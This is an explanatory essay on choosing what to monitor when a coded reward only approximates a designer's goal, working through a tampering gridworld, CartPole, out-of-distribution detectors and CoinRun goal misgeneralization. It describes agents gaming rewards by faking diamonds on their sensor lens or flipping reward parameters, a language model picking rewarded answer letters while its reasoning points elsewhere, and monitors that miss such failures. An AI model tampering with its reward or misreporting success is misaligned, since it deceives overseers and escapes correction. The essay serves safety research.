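# Which variables to monitor when a designed reward only approximates what its designer wanted

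## What a coded reward depends on, and what its designer wanted

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, with a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Often a programmer specifies how to calculate the reward in a few lines of code.

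A coded reward depends only on the variables it reads. The programmer wanted something in the world, such as a clean floor or a passenger at the right address, and those variables are only correlated with it. The reward and the goal usually agree in the situations the programmer tried, but they may not agree later, and an operator who wants an early warning has to choose what to monitor. The candidates are the variables the reward reads, the features of a situation that the trained policy responds to, and the goal itself, which nobody observes directly.

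### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a gridworld, a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the board is a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the score at each time step should be

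reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

This is the intended reward, the scoring of outcomes that the designer has in mind. Here it fits on one line, but for most real tasks nobody writes it down in full. The proxy reward is the one the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues call the proxy the "observed" reward, while *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses "true" reward and "proxy". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the true objective as unobserved and lists what developers use in its place: human annotations, labels from AI systems, or programs that verify an answer.

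In the simplest version of the game, the two rewards are the same because the code has direct access to the board. In a harder version, the code has access only to a view of the four tiles above and to the right of the agent, and it counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles corrupt the view. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the visible tiles, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped over part of a camera lens. An attempt to add a fifth fake removes them all.

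Two equations describe the set-up, with S for the state of the board, O for the observation and R for the proxy reward:

O = O(S; Θ^O)

R = R(O; Θ^R)

The first equation makes the observation a function of the state. The parameter Θ^O (theta-O) determines which function, such as a clean lens or a lens with one picture on it. The second equation is the reward code, and Θ^R determines its formula. The full model lets the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions, but the latest observation is enough here. Θ^O describes the measurement link, which is the relation between the facts the designer cares about and the reward's inputs.

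The board in this version holds one real diamond and one rock. Suppose the agent stands where all four visible tiles lie inside the goal area.

| What the agent has done | Real diamonds in goal area | Real rocks in goal area | Diamonds in view | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the diamond in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added four fake diamonds | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
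| Added one fake diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pushed in the diamond and the rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four fakes score 4 on the proxy reward and 0 on the intended one, while honest work scores 1 on both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites the standard definition, under which a proxy is "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the intended reward. The paper adds that hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

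The one-fake case is harder to catch with an alarm, because the view contains a single diamond, exactly as it does after an honest run. When the agent pushes in the rock as well, the gap opens without any tampering. The view is accurate, but a formula that counts only diamonds ignores the rock. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent can collect unintended reward from states that the code scores too highly without touching the measurement link.

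### Parents, ancestors and correlates

A causal graph records which variables depend on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the rule for drawing one: an arrow runs from X to Y just in case X figures as an argument in the equation for Y, and the equation leaves out anything that makes no difference to the result. For the gridworld, the main line of the graph is

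real diamonds and rocks → observation → proxy reward

with a further arrow into the observation from the measurement link. A separate arrow runs from the real diamonds and rocks to the intended reward. Once the code exists, no arrow connects the intended reward to the proxy.

X is a parent of Y if an arrow leads straight from X to Y. The parents of a coded reward are the variables its code reads, which here means the observation. Its ancestors are its parents and everything that influences them, including the real diamonds, the state of the lens and the agent's earlier actions. The agent's actions can affect the reward by two routes. The designer was counting on the first, in which pushing a diamond changes the board, then the view, then the reward. In the second, taping on a picture changes the state of the lens, then the view, then the reward. Everitt and colleagues caution that such a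 path shows only that an influence is possible, while the absence of a path rules one out.

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its usual equation while leaving every other equation unchanged. Putting a real diamond into the goal area by hand changes the view and both rewards, while painting a diamond into the view changes only the proxy reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farmer's lawn sprinkler to explain how intervening differs from observing. Selecting the occasions when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes also selects a time of year, because the season governs how long it runs. Setting it to ten minutes does not affect the season. Similarly, a diamond in the view is good evidence of a diamond on the board as long as nobody has painted it there.

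A spurious correlate is a variable that correlates with a target in training without causing it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture around them and may fail on a cow at the beach. In the gridworld, the observation is a parent of the proxy reward but only a correlate of the intended reward, because the real diamonds drive both the observation and the intended reward. We therefore can't determine whether a reward "relies on a spurious variable" until we specify which reward is the target.

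### Two kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The term covers two things that need different responses.

In one kind of shift, the frequencies of values change while the relations between variables hold. For example, new boards contain five diamonds instead of one, and the lens is clean. This is usually called covariate shift. P(X), the distribution of the inputs, changes, but P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, does not. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow is new to the detector, but a car in snow still counts as a car. In the other kind, a relation itself changes. For example, the same board now produces a different view because there is a picture on the lens. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning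 Algorithms* (2019) defines such a shift in the mechanism behind a variable V as a change in P(V | parents of V).

A shift monitor, which raises an alarm when chosen variables or relations differ from training, may not be able to tell real diamonds from fake ones, because four of either in view give the same count. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) give each variable a true value and a recorded one, and look at the effects further along the graph. If an industrial pressure gauge breaks, the recorded pressure is wrong but everything that depends on the real pressure carries on as normal, whereas if the real pressure changes, its effects change too. In the gridworld, a second look from another tile can distinguish the diamonds, because a real one stays where it is when the agent walks away and a fake one moves with the lens.

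Suhr and colleagues show that the test cannot distinguish a false reading from a real change when the true value has no further effects and errors of either kind look alike. Both then produce the same data, so collecting more does not help. Their model also assumes that anomalies are rare, but an agent that has learned to tape pictures to its lens will do so on every run.

### Why unaltered code cannot shift

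The proxy reward's mechanism is its code, and its parents are the inputs to that code. As long as nobody edits the code, the same inputs produce the same reward in training and in use, so P(R | O) cannot change. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when a mechanism upstream changes and the target's own mechanism does not, the distribution of the target given its direct causes stays the same, while its distribution given more remote causes may change. In the gridworld, a view with four diamonds earns 4 both before and after the lens picks up its pictures, but an empty goal area earns 0 before and 4 after.

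For physical systems, this kind of stability is an assumption. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) defends it with the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what one feeds into it. For code, anyone can check it, but it holds only while the code is unaltered. In another version of the gridworld, certain tiles hold the reward's own parameters, and standing on them flips the values between −1 and +1, so the formula changes during use. A checksum of the reward file would catch that sort of edit far more reliably than statistics on the inputs.

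So an alarm on the inputs can be evidence about the policy, but it is never evidence that the code has begun to score differently. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) notes that a learned prediction rule may need adapting to a new region of inputs even if P(Y | X) is the same there, because learning from finite data can favour simple functions that fit well where the training data were dense. A policy is also learned from finite experience, so unfamiliar inputs are a reason to doubt it.

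The alarm can also be evidence about the measurement link. The designer uses the view as a sign of real diamonds, which means reasoning from an effect back to its cause. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* warns that in this direction a shift in the inputs usually changes the conditional, which here is the probability that a diamond in view is real. As an invented example, suppose the camera always shows a diamond that is there, and also shows one on 2% of empty tiles. If half the tiles in training hold diamonds, then 98% of the diamonds in view are real (0.50 out of 0.51). If only 1% of tiles hold diamonds, the figure drops to about 34% (0.010 out of 0.0298). The camera and the code work exactly as before, but the proxy reward has become a poor guide to the intended one only because diamonds are rarer.

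One case doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Suppose the code reads rocks correctly but the programmer gave them the wrong sign, and no training board had a rock near the goal. When rocks start to appear there, the code still reads them correctly, and the policy may be doing what the reward favours. The alarm then means only that the system has reached inputs on which nobody compared the coded reward with the intended one. Whether the two differ there depends on what the designer wanted, which can't be learned from the inputs or the policy.

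### Where to cut the graph

An instruction to monitor the reward's parents is incomplete, because which variables count as parents depends on which variables the graph contains. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, takes this point from the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause. In a graph that contains only x and z, x may be a direct cause of z, then become an indirect cause once someone adds a variable y that lies between them.

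Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, and builds the reward on its output. When the robot meets lava, the perception system returns a meaningless classification, so the reward is arbitrary. The parents of that reward depend on how Alice draws the causal graph. If the graph contains only terrain and reward, the parent is terrain. If she adds the classifier, its output becomes the parent instead. If she counts the classifier as part of the reward code, the parents are the camera's pixels. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) works through the same effect in an image classifier. The direct influence of a person's youth on the predicted label ranges from all of the total influence to none of it, depending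 on how many physical features the graph places between them, while the total stays the same. By the same reasoning, terrain influences Alice's reward however she draws the graph, even when it isn't a parent.

The choice of variable determines what a monitor can catch. If the classifier can output only a fixed set of labels, it will give lava one of them, and a monitor on its output may detect nothing unusual. A monitor on the pixels is more likely to detect the lava, since nothing in training looked like it, but it will probably also flag shadows and wet leaves. Monitoring the terrain itself would be ideal if anyone had direct access to it. As long as the code is unaltered, the reward remains the same function of the pixels and of the classifier's output, but not of the terrain, because the camera and the weather also affect the pixels.

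Everitt and colleagues give a practical reason to draw the boundary where the digital data begins. A reward function takes a concrete string of bits as input and is "arbitrarily queryable", meaning that anyone can give it any input and see what it returns. The function that maps the world to those bits takes a state of the world as input, which is much harder to set up on demand.

### Three candidates for monitoring

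The case for watching the reward's input variables is that the list is known and, in one sense, complete. Kaddour and colleagues state the Markov condition for causal graphs in general, which says that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything else that is not downstream of it. Once a monitor has the inputs, no other fact about the board or the lens adds information about the proxy reward. No other candidate has this guarantee, and monitoring the inputs takes little effort. But the guarantee covers only the proxy reward. If there is one fake diamond on the lens, the count in view is the same as after honest work, so monitoring that count would not reveal the fake.

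The argument for monitoring policy features, the properties of a situation on which the trained policy's choice of action depends, is different. An agent does harm through its actions, and a finished policy can often run without anybody computing the reward. The reward may also have been correct. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, reserve "reward hacking" for objectives that a system can optimise without doing the intended task. Goal misgeneralization is a separate failure, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Suppose that on every training board the diamond starts just to the left of the goal area. A policy that pushes whatever is in that spot earns the full reward. If a rock is there instead, the same policy delivers the rock, even though the lens is clean and the reward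 formula is correct. A monitor of policy features could in principle catch this, because the object in that spot is no longer the diamond. But the features are hard to find, because a policy, unlike a coded reward, does not come with a list of the variables it depends on.

The case for monitoring the designer's goal is that the other two variables are only proxies for it, and each can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Boards with five real diamonds produce new inputs to the reward and may well be new to the policy, so either monitor might raise an alarm even though the designer would be delighted. The intended reward distinguishes that case from four fake diamonds on the lens, but nobody can observe it, so any monitor has to infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming that it produced good behaviour in the training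 environment. Everitt and colleagues consider rewards computed from the agent's beliefs about the board, which help only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

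## CartPole: why the variables a reward reads are not enough

Suppose a robot learns to wash dishes in one kitchen and then moves to another with different wallpaper. A monitor that compares camera images with the training images will probably raise an alarm, even though wallpaper has nothing to do with dishes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, use this example to explain which differences between environments a learner can safely ignore. Their answer is also the best argument for building a monitor around the causes of the reward. If the wallpaper cannot influence the reward, now or later, the monitor can leave it out and raise fewer false alarms. But including variables that affect the reward only later makes the list of causes considerably longer, even in CartPole, a popular test task with just four variables.

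### What the code reads

CartPole simulates a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. At each time step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, trying to keep the pole upright. It observes the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard version, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The reward is +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls.

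The published code first calculates the new state, then compares x and θ with their limits and sets a flag called "terminated". The reward is 1 while the flag is false and on the step when it becomes true. It drops to 0 only if someone keeps running the simulation after that step. *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, an adapted copy of the environment, contains the same branch. Position and angle therefore determine when the rewards stop, but never change their size during an episode. Gymnasium also offers an older scheme that gives a reward of 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the last one, so the reward's value does depend on x and θ in that scheme.

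Neither velocity appears in the test. Zhang and colleagues also point out that position and angle are enough to predict the reward in CartPole, but predicting the return, the total reward still to come, requires both velocities too.

### An upright pole that is about to fall

Suppose somebody knocks the pole while the cart is at rest in the centre, so that the pole is exactly vertical but turning at θ̇ = 3 radians (about 172°) per second. Each step of the simulation lasts 0.02 seconds and adds 0.02 × θ̇ to the pole's angle. With the code's usual constants (a push of 10, a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5), the most helpful push reduces θ̇ by about 0.29 on the first step and by less as the pole leans further. The table shows what happens if the agent makes that push at every step.

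| Step | Pole angle | Angular velocity (radians per second) | Total reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4° | 2.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.5° | 2.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.3° | 2.18 | 3 |
| 4 | 11.8° | 1.94 | 4 |
| 5 | 14.0° (episode over) | 1.72 | 5 |

The return is 5. A good policy can collect 500 from the same position and angle if the pole starts at rest. If the pole started at 2 radians per second, the same pushes would stop it at about 9.6°, short of the limit.

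At step 0 a monitor of position and angle detects nothing unusual, since both have the most ordinary values possible. Whether it raises an alarm later, and when, depends on the data used to define what is normal. If those data include early training, when the agent kept dropping the pole, every angle up to 12° counts as normal and the monitor may never raise an alarm. If they come only from the finished policy, which keeps the pole close to vertical, the alarm will probably come at step 1 or 2. A monitor of angular velocity could raise it at step 0. An engineer could also have the first monitor store the previous angle and divide the change by 0.02 seconds, but it would then be monitoring angular velocity.

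### Finding the ancestors from data

In CartPole, anyone can read the causes of the reward from the code. For a task with unknown dynamics, Zhang and colleagues use invariant causal prediction, a method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016. It estimates the direct causes of a target variable using data from several environments. The environments must differ, but the mechanism that determines the target must be the same in all of them.

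1. Choose a subset of the candidate variables and fit a linear prediction of the target from that subset, using the data from all environments together.
2. Check whether the prediction errors follow the same distribution in every environment. If they don't, reject the subset.
3. Repeat for every other subset.
4. Keep the variables that appear in all the subsets that passed.

The method works because the true causes predict the target equally well in every environment. The subset made up of exactly those causes should therefore pass, so any variable common to all the passing subsets must be a true cause. A variable that merely correlated with the target in one environment tends to produce different errors in another. The drawback is that the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, from 16 for CartPole's four variables to over a billion for thirty.

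One run finds only parents. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the method on the reward, then on each variable it returns, and so on until nothing new appears. Applied to the older CartPole reward, the first round should return x and θ. The next would add ẋ, because velocity changes position, and θ̇ for the same reason. The accelerations depend on the angle, the angular velocity and the push, so the search then stops with all four variables. The colour of the track would never enter the list. (This is an illustration of the search order, since the algorithm assumes linear relations and CartPole's accelerations are not linear.)

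### Theorem 1

Zhang and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A state abstraction φ is a rule that discards part of the description of a state and so treats some different states as the same. The abstraction is "model-irrelevance" if it discards nothing that matters for the task. Formally, whenever φ(x) = φ(x′), two conditions must hold for every action a:

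R(x, a) = R(x′, a)

P(G | x, a) = P(G | x′, a) for every group G of states that φ treats as the same

States that φ groups together must have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group next. In the kitchen, φ could keep each dish's location and dirtiness and discard the wallpaper.

Let S_R be the set of variables the reward reads, and let S be S_R together with all its ancestors in the causal graph of the dynamics. Write [x]_S for the state x with every variable outside S deleted. The map φ(x) = [x]_S is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family (Theorem 1).

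The reward reads only variables in S, so two states that agree on S earn the same reward. The parents of every variable in S are also in S, so the two states also give the same probabilities for the next values of S. The same argument applies to every later step. The variables the reward reads, x and θ, are not enough on their own because they determine the reward but not the next angle. An upright pole at rest and one in mid-swing can have the same x and θ but lead to different angles.

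The result assumes that each observation determines the underlying state, so no relevant variable is hidden. It also assumes that the components of the next observation are independent of each other given the current one. The environments must be interventions on single variables, which, according to an appendix, must not be ancestors of the reward. A family of such environments is called a "block MDP", in which the observations vary while the underlying dynamics and reward stay the same.

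### What the experiments tested

The first experiment uses three variables. At each step, x₁ and x₂ keep their previous values plus noise, while x₃ takes the previous value of x₂ plus noise. Zhang and colleagues trained on three environments with different noise, and their method kept x₁ and x₂. They then set x₃ to new values by hand. A predictor that used only x₁ and x₂ had no generalization error, but the errors of a least-squares predictor that used all three variables grew without limit as x₃ moved away from its training values.

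Camera images don't come with a list of variables, so Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to separate what stays the same across environments from what changes. Theorem 1 does not cover this version. On a simulated running robot, with two background colours in training and two new ones in testing, the network predicted the robot's motion better than a model trained on the pooled data. In a separate test with new camera angles, its errors in imitating an expert's actions increased much more slowly than those of the comparison methods.

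The last experiment again uses a cart and pole, but the agent must first swing the pole up. The observation included an extra number, which was one of the true state variables multiplied by one in the first training environment, two in the second, and three in the test environment. Zhang and colleagues also added a little noise to the true variable, which made an agent more likely to rely on the noiseless copy. Across ten random seeds, their method lost far less performance in the test environment than an ordinary agent trained on both training environments. The ordinary agent failed even without the added noise.

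### When an ancestor changes

Theorem 1 supports leaving the wallpaper out of a monitor, but it assumes that no ancestor changes, so it does not cover cases where one does. Gravity, the masses and the length of the pole are constants in CartPole's code and are absent from the observation. If someone fits a longer pole, the same angle, velocity and push lead to a different next angle. All four observed variables may look normal at first, even though the relation between them has changed.

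Learning the list from data is also limited, because Zhang and colleagues prove that the data may not reveal whether a variable belongs in the abstraction if it has the same value in every training environment. A monitor's designer therefore can't assume a variable is harmless just because no harm from it appeared in training.

General out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for reinforcement learning, which flag states unlike the training data, address part of this problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight of them on a simulated moon lander. The simplest is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the training average, relative to the usual spread. As an invented example, suppose that angular velocity under the trained policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and is uncorrelated with the other variables. The knocked pole is then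 10 standard deviations from the average and scores 10² = 100, while a detector given only position and angle scores it 0. But if the detector also reads the brightness of the room, a new lamp that makes the room 10 standard deviations brighter than usual also scores 100. Using only the ancestors as inputs would exclude brightness and keep angular velocity.

To catch the longer pole, a detector has to learn how each state leads to the next. One of the eight predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as a transition whose probability differs from training. That definition covers the longer pole, but it doesn't refer to the reward, so it would also include a change in how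 the wallpaper fades. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of training, and reports roughly 600 times less computation and about 5 points more accuracy than strong alternatives. Neither statistic is chosen for its relevance to the reward. Mittag and colleagues found that several methods identified corrupted observations accurately, but that changes in the effects of actions were still hard to detect.

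*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher et al., 2024) tested whether such alarms come in time to be useful. A robot arm had to move a box to a target, with a reward of −1 per step until the box got there. In one test the box was 20 times heavier, and its weight was not among the 25 numbers the robot observed. The robot still succeeded in 82 of 100 attempts, compared with 99 normally, but it dropped the box dangerously in 30.

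Across five disturbances, three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random disturbed case higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Haider and colleagues then counted only alarms that came early enough for stopping the arm to prevent a drop. The average detection rate was then between 52% and 65%, with false-positive rates above 80%. For the heavy box, the detector that modelled the dynamics caught 43% of cases in time, while the one that compared single states caught 10%. When the box instead started near the edge of the table, an unusual value of an observed variable, the single-state detector did best, at 92%.

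### Selecting by relevance to the task

A monitor that responded only to changes that matter would avoid those false alarms. Haider and colleagues mention the option of treating two situations as similar if their expected future rewards are similar. This would separate the knocked pole, with 5 points to come, from the pole at rest, with up to 500. They caution that the reward is usually unavailable during use. A learned estimate of future reward could replace it, but may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations the monitor is supposed to catch.

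*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a different signal that also depends on the task. A VLA (vision-language-action) model is a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements, and the method uses the model's internal activity to estimate how far the task has advanced. When the robot enters unfamiliar states, it can no longer make progress, so the estimate should stall. The detector was trained only on normal runs of six tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on tasks seen in training and 0.851 on unseen tasks, where one competing detector scored 0.917. New wallpaper shouldn't change the estimate if it doesn't slow the robot. But the signal comes from the policy rather than from the causes of the reward, so a robot doing the wrong task competently might still show steady progress.

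Theorem 1 also can't help when the reward trains the agent to do the wrong task, because it assumes the given reward is correct. That assumption is reasonable in the simulator, where the code reads the pole's actual angle and the designer wants the pole upright. On a physical cart with an angle sensor stuck at zero, the same code would keep giving a reward of +1 even with the pole lying on the track.

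Even with a correct reward, a trained policy may respond to variables other than those it needs according to the theorem. Zhang and colleagues did not run a monitor in the swing-up experiment, but its design suggests that a monitor limited to the reward's ancestors would have had no reason to raise an alarm when the extra number tripled, because that number was not an ancestor. Raising no alarm would have been a mistake for the ordinary agent, which failed, though not for the agent that had learned to ignore the number.

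## CoinRun: a correct reward and a policy that follows something else

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. The designer wants the agent to get the coin, so the proxy reward and the intended reward agree wherever the coin is. But the trained policy heads for the right-hand end of the level whether or not the coin is there.

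In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, using screen images as input. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin earn the same reward in the training levels, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever is easier to learn.

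The route to the right often passes the coin, so even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes collect it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a script that cycles through three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the script in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding hazards could account for the entire gap. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents collected the coin more often than that, so it may have had some influence on them.

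When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more randomization helped further.

### Why the score falls

In CoinRun, the score falls when the agent misses the coin, because the reward code correctly gives it nothing. In the gridworld, the score stayed high because the code counted pictures of diamonds on the lens as real diamonds. Langosco and colleagues use this contrast to separate a wrong reward from a wrong learned goal. An operator who still computes the reward during use could therefore detect the CoinRun failure from the score, but only after the agent has missed the coin.

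A low score doesn't show whether an agent competently pursued the wrong goal or lacked competence, since an agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle also earns nothing. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow an expert bot that knows the order. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. Its skill at following left it with a lower score than doing nothing, which would have earned about 0.

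Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a formal test. They calculate how probable a path τ is if an agent is pursuing some goal, p_agt(τ), and how probable it is if a "device" is reacting to its surroundings without one, p_dev(τ). A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small gridworld, paths to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random after starting somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be capable of doing the intended task in the new setting.

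### The actor, the critic and the wall

Anyone monitoring "the policy's features" first has to decide which part of the agent to look at. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor.

To find out what raised the critic's value estimates, Langosco and colleagues compared them on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor pursuing the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached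 the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

In this agent, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so those layers have to supply whatever the critic uses to recognise the end of the level, even though the actor doesn't stop there. A network encodes a feature if someone can recover that feature from its internal activity, and it acts on the feature if changing the feature changes its actions. Moving the coin and opening the wall test whether the agent acts on a feature. A monitor on the shared layers could flag a change that affects the critic's output but not the agent's actions.

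In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate image-processing layers and measured what each set learned in Procgen, the family of games that includes CoinRun. Compared with shared layers, the critic's layers held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while the actor's held 20% less. Information linking one moment to the next rose by 324% in the critic's layers and fell by 96% in the actor's. The actor's layers are therefore better to monitor when the goal is to predict actions.

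Language models can show a similar gap. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses a biased training set in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice question is A, and the trained model chooses answers by their position. The paper measures the mismatch between reasoning and choice by counting cases in which the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer but the model picks the rewarded letter.

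### What the monitors detected

The CoinRun reward depends on the positions of the agent and the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so a monitor that reads the coin's coordinates could raise an alarm at the start of a test level that places the coin elsewhere, before the agent moves. No experiment described here tested that monitor, but the result follows from the set-up. An engineer who monitored only the game's signal that the agent has reached the coin would see nothing unusual until the agent had already gone past it.

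Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, ran several monitors on CoinRun. Whenever a monitor raised an alarm, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the next action. Some monitors learned what was normal from the training levels. Two others learned when to hand control to the second agent by training on the test levels. This would rarely be possible in real use, but it shows how well a monitor could perform with the available information.

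| What the monitor read | Where it learned | When it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the choice of action | Training levels | Mostly at the right-hand wall, rarely at the coin |
| Policy features, scored for how unusual they were | Training levels | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
| Screen image | Test levels | 11.4% of the time with the coin present, 0% with it absent |
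| Policy features | Test levels | 6.1% of the time with the coin present, 13.4% with it absent |

The agent got more coins with any of these monitors than it got alone. But a monitor that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than action uncertainty, and about as well as the anomaly scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect it did well because it asked early in the level, before the agent made its mistake. Scoring how unusual whole screen images were worked barely better than action uncertainty, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

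The monitor trained on screen images detected the misplaced coin, so the images contained enough information to recognise it. Neither monitor of policy features responded to it. If a policy ignores the coin, moving the coin may not change the features the policy acts on, which would leave a monitor limited to those features with nothing to detect.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, but their evidence doesn't quite show this. Many of the misplaced coins lay on ledges, so the second practised monitor could earn a high reward by asking for help near ledges, without recognising a coin. Like the agent it was helping, the monitor may have learned a correlate of the coin because the correlate worked well enough.

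### Predicting what the policy will follow

An operator can't tell from an alarm on the coin's position whether the agent will go to the coin or to the wall, because the coin's coordinates are the same for a good agent and a bad one. Studying policy features helps because they show which changes will alter the agent's behaviour. An operator who knows that the policy moves right can predict that moving the coin won't change the agent's route, and that the agent would go the wrong way in a mirrored level with the coin on the left. Coin position and policy features are most useful together, since a moved coin is a problem only if the policy ignores it.

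Working out what a policy follows can be difficult, as another test by Langosco and colleagues shows. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The obvious interpretation is that the agent had learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

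*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a more specific explanation, based on more than 1,000 agents trained in simpler mazes. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. An agent that relies on green will miss a pure red line and go to the gem. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and training levels, could also have different preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that shrinking the images in the original maze had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, which may have inflated the 89%.

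In newer experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object one score per agent, and in 89.73% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen together. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so an operator who relied only on a record of the latest training task could be misled.

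Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of readable tests. In one task, the goal and a patch of lava were always in the same places, and inspecting the tree revealed that the agent had not learned the general task. When the positions later changed, the agent got stuck, as predicted from the tree. Getting stuck, however, is closer to a loss of capability than to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

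### When a policy's habits create the correlation

In CoinRun, the experimenters created the correlation between the coin and the wall. But an agent's own behaviour can also create a correlation that the agent then relies on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023).

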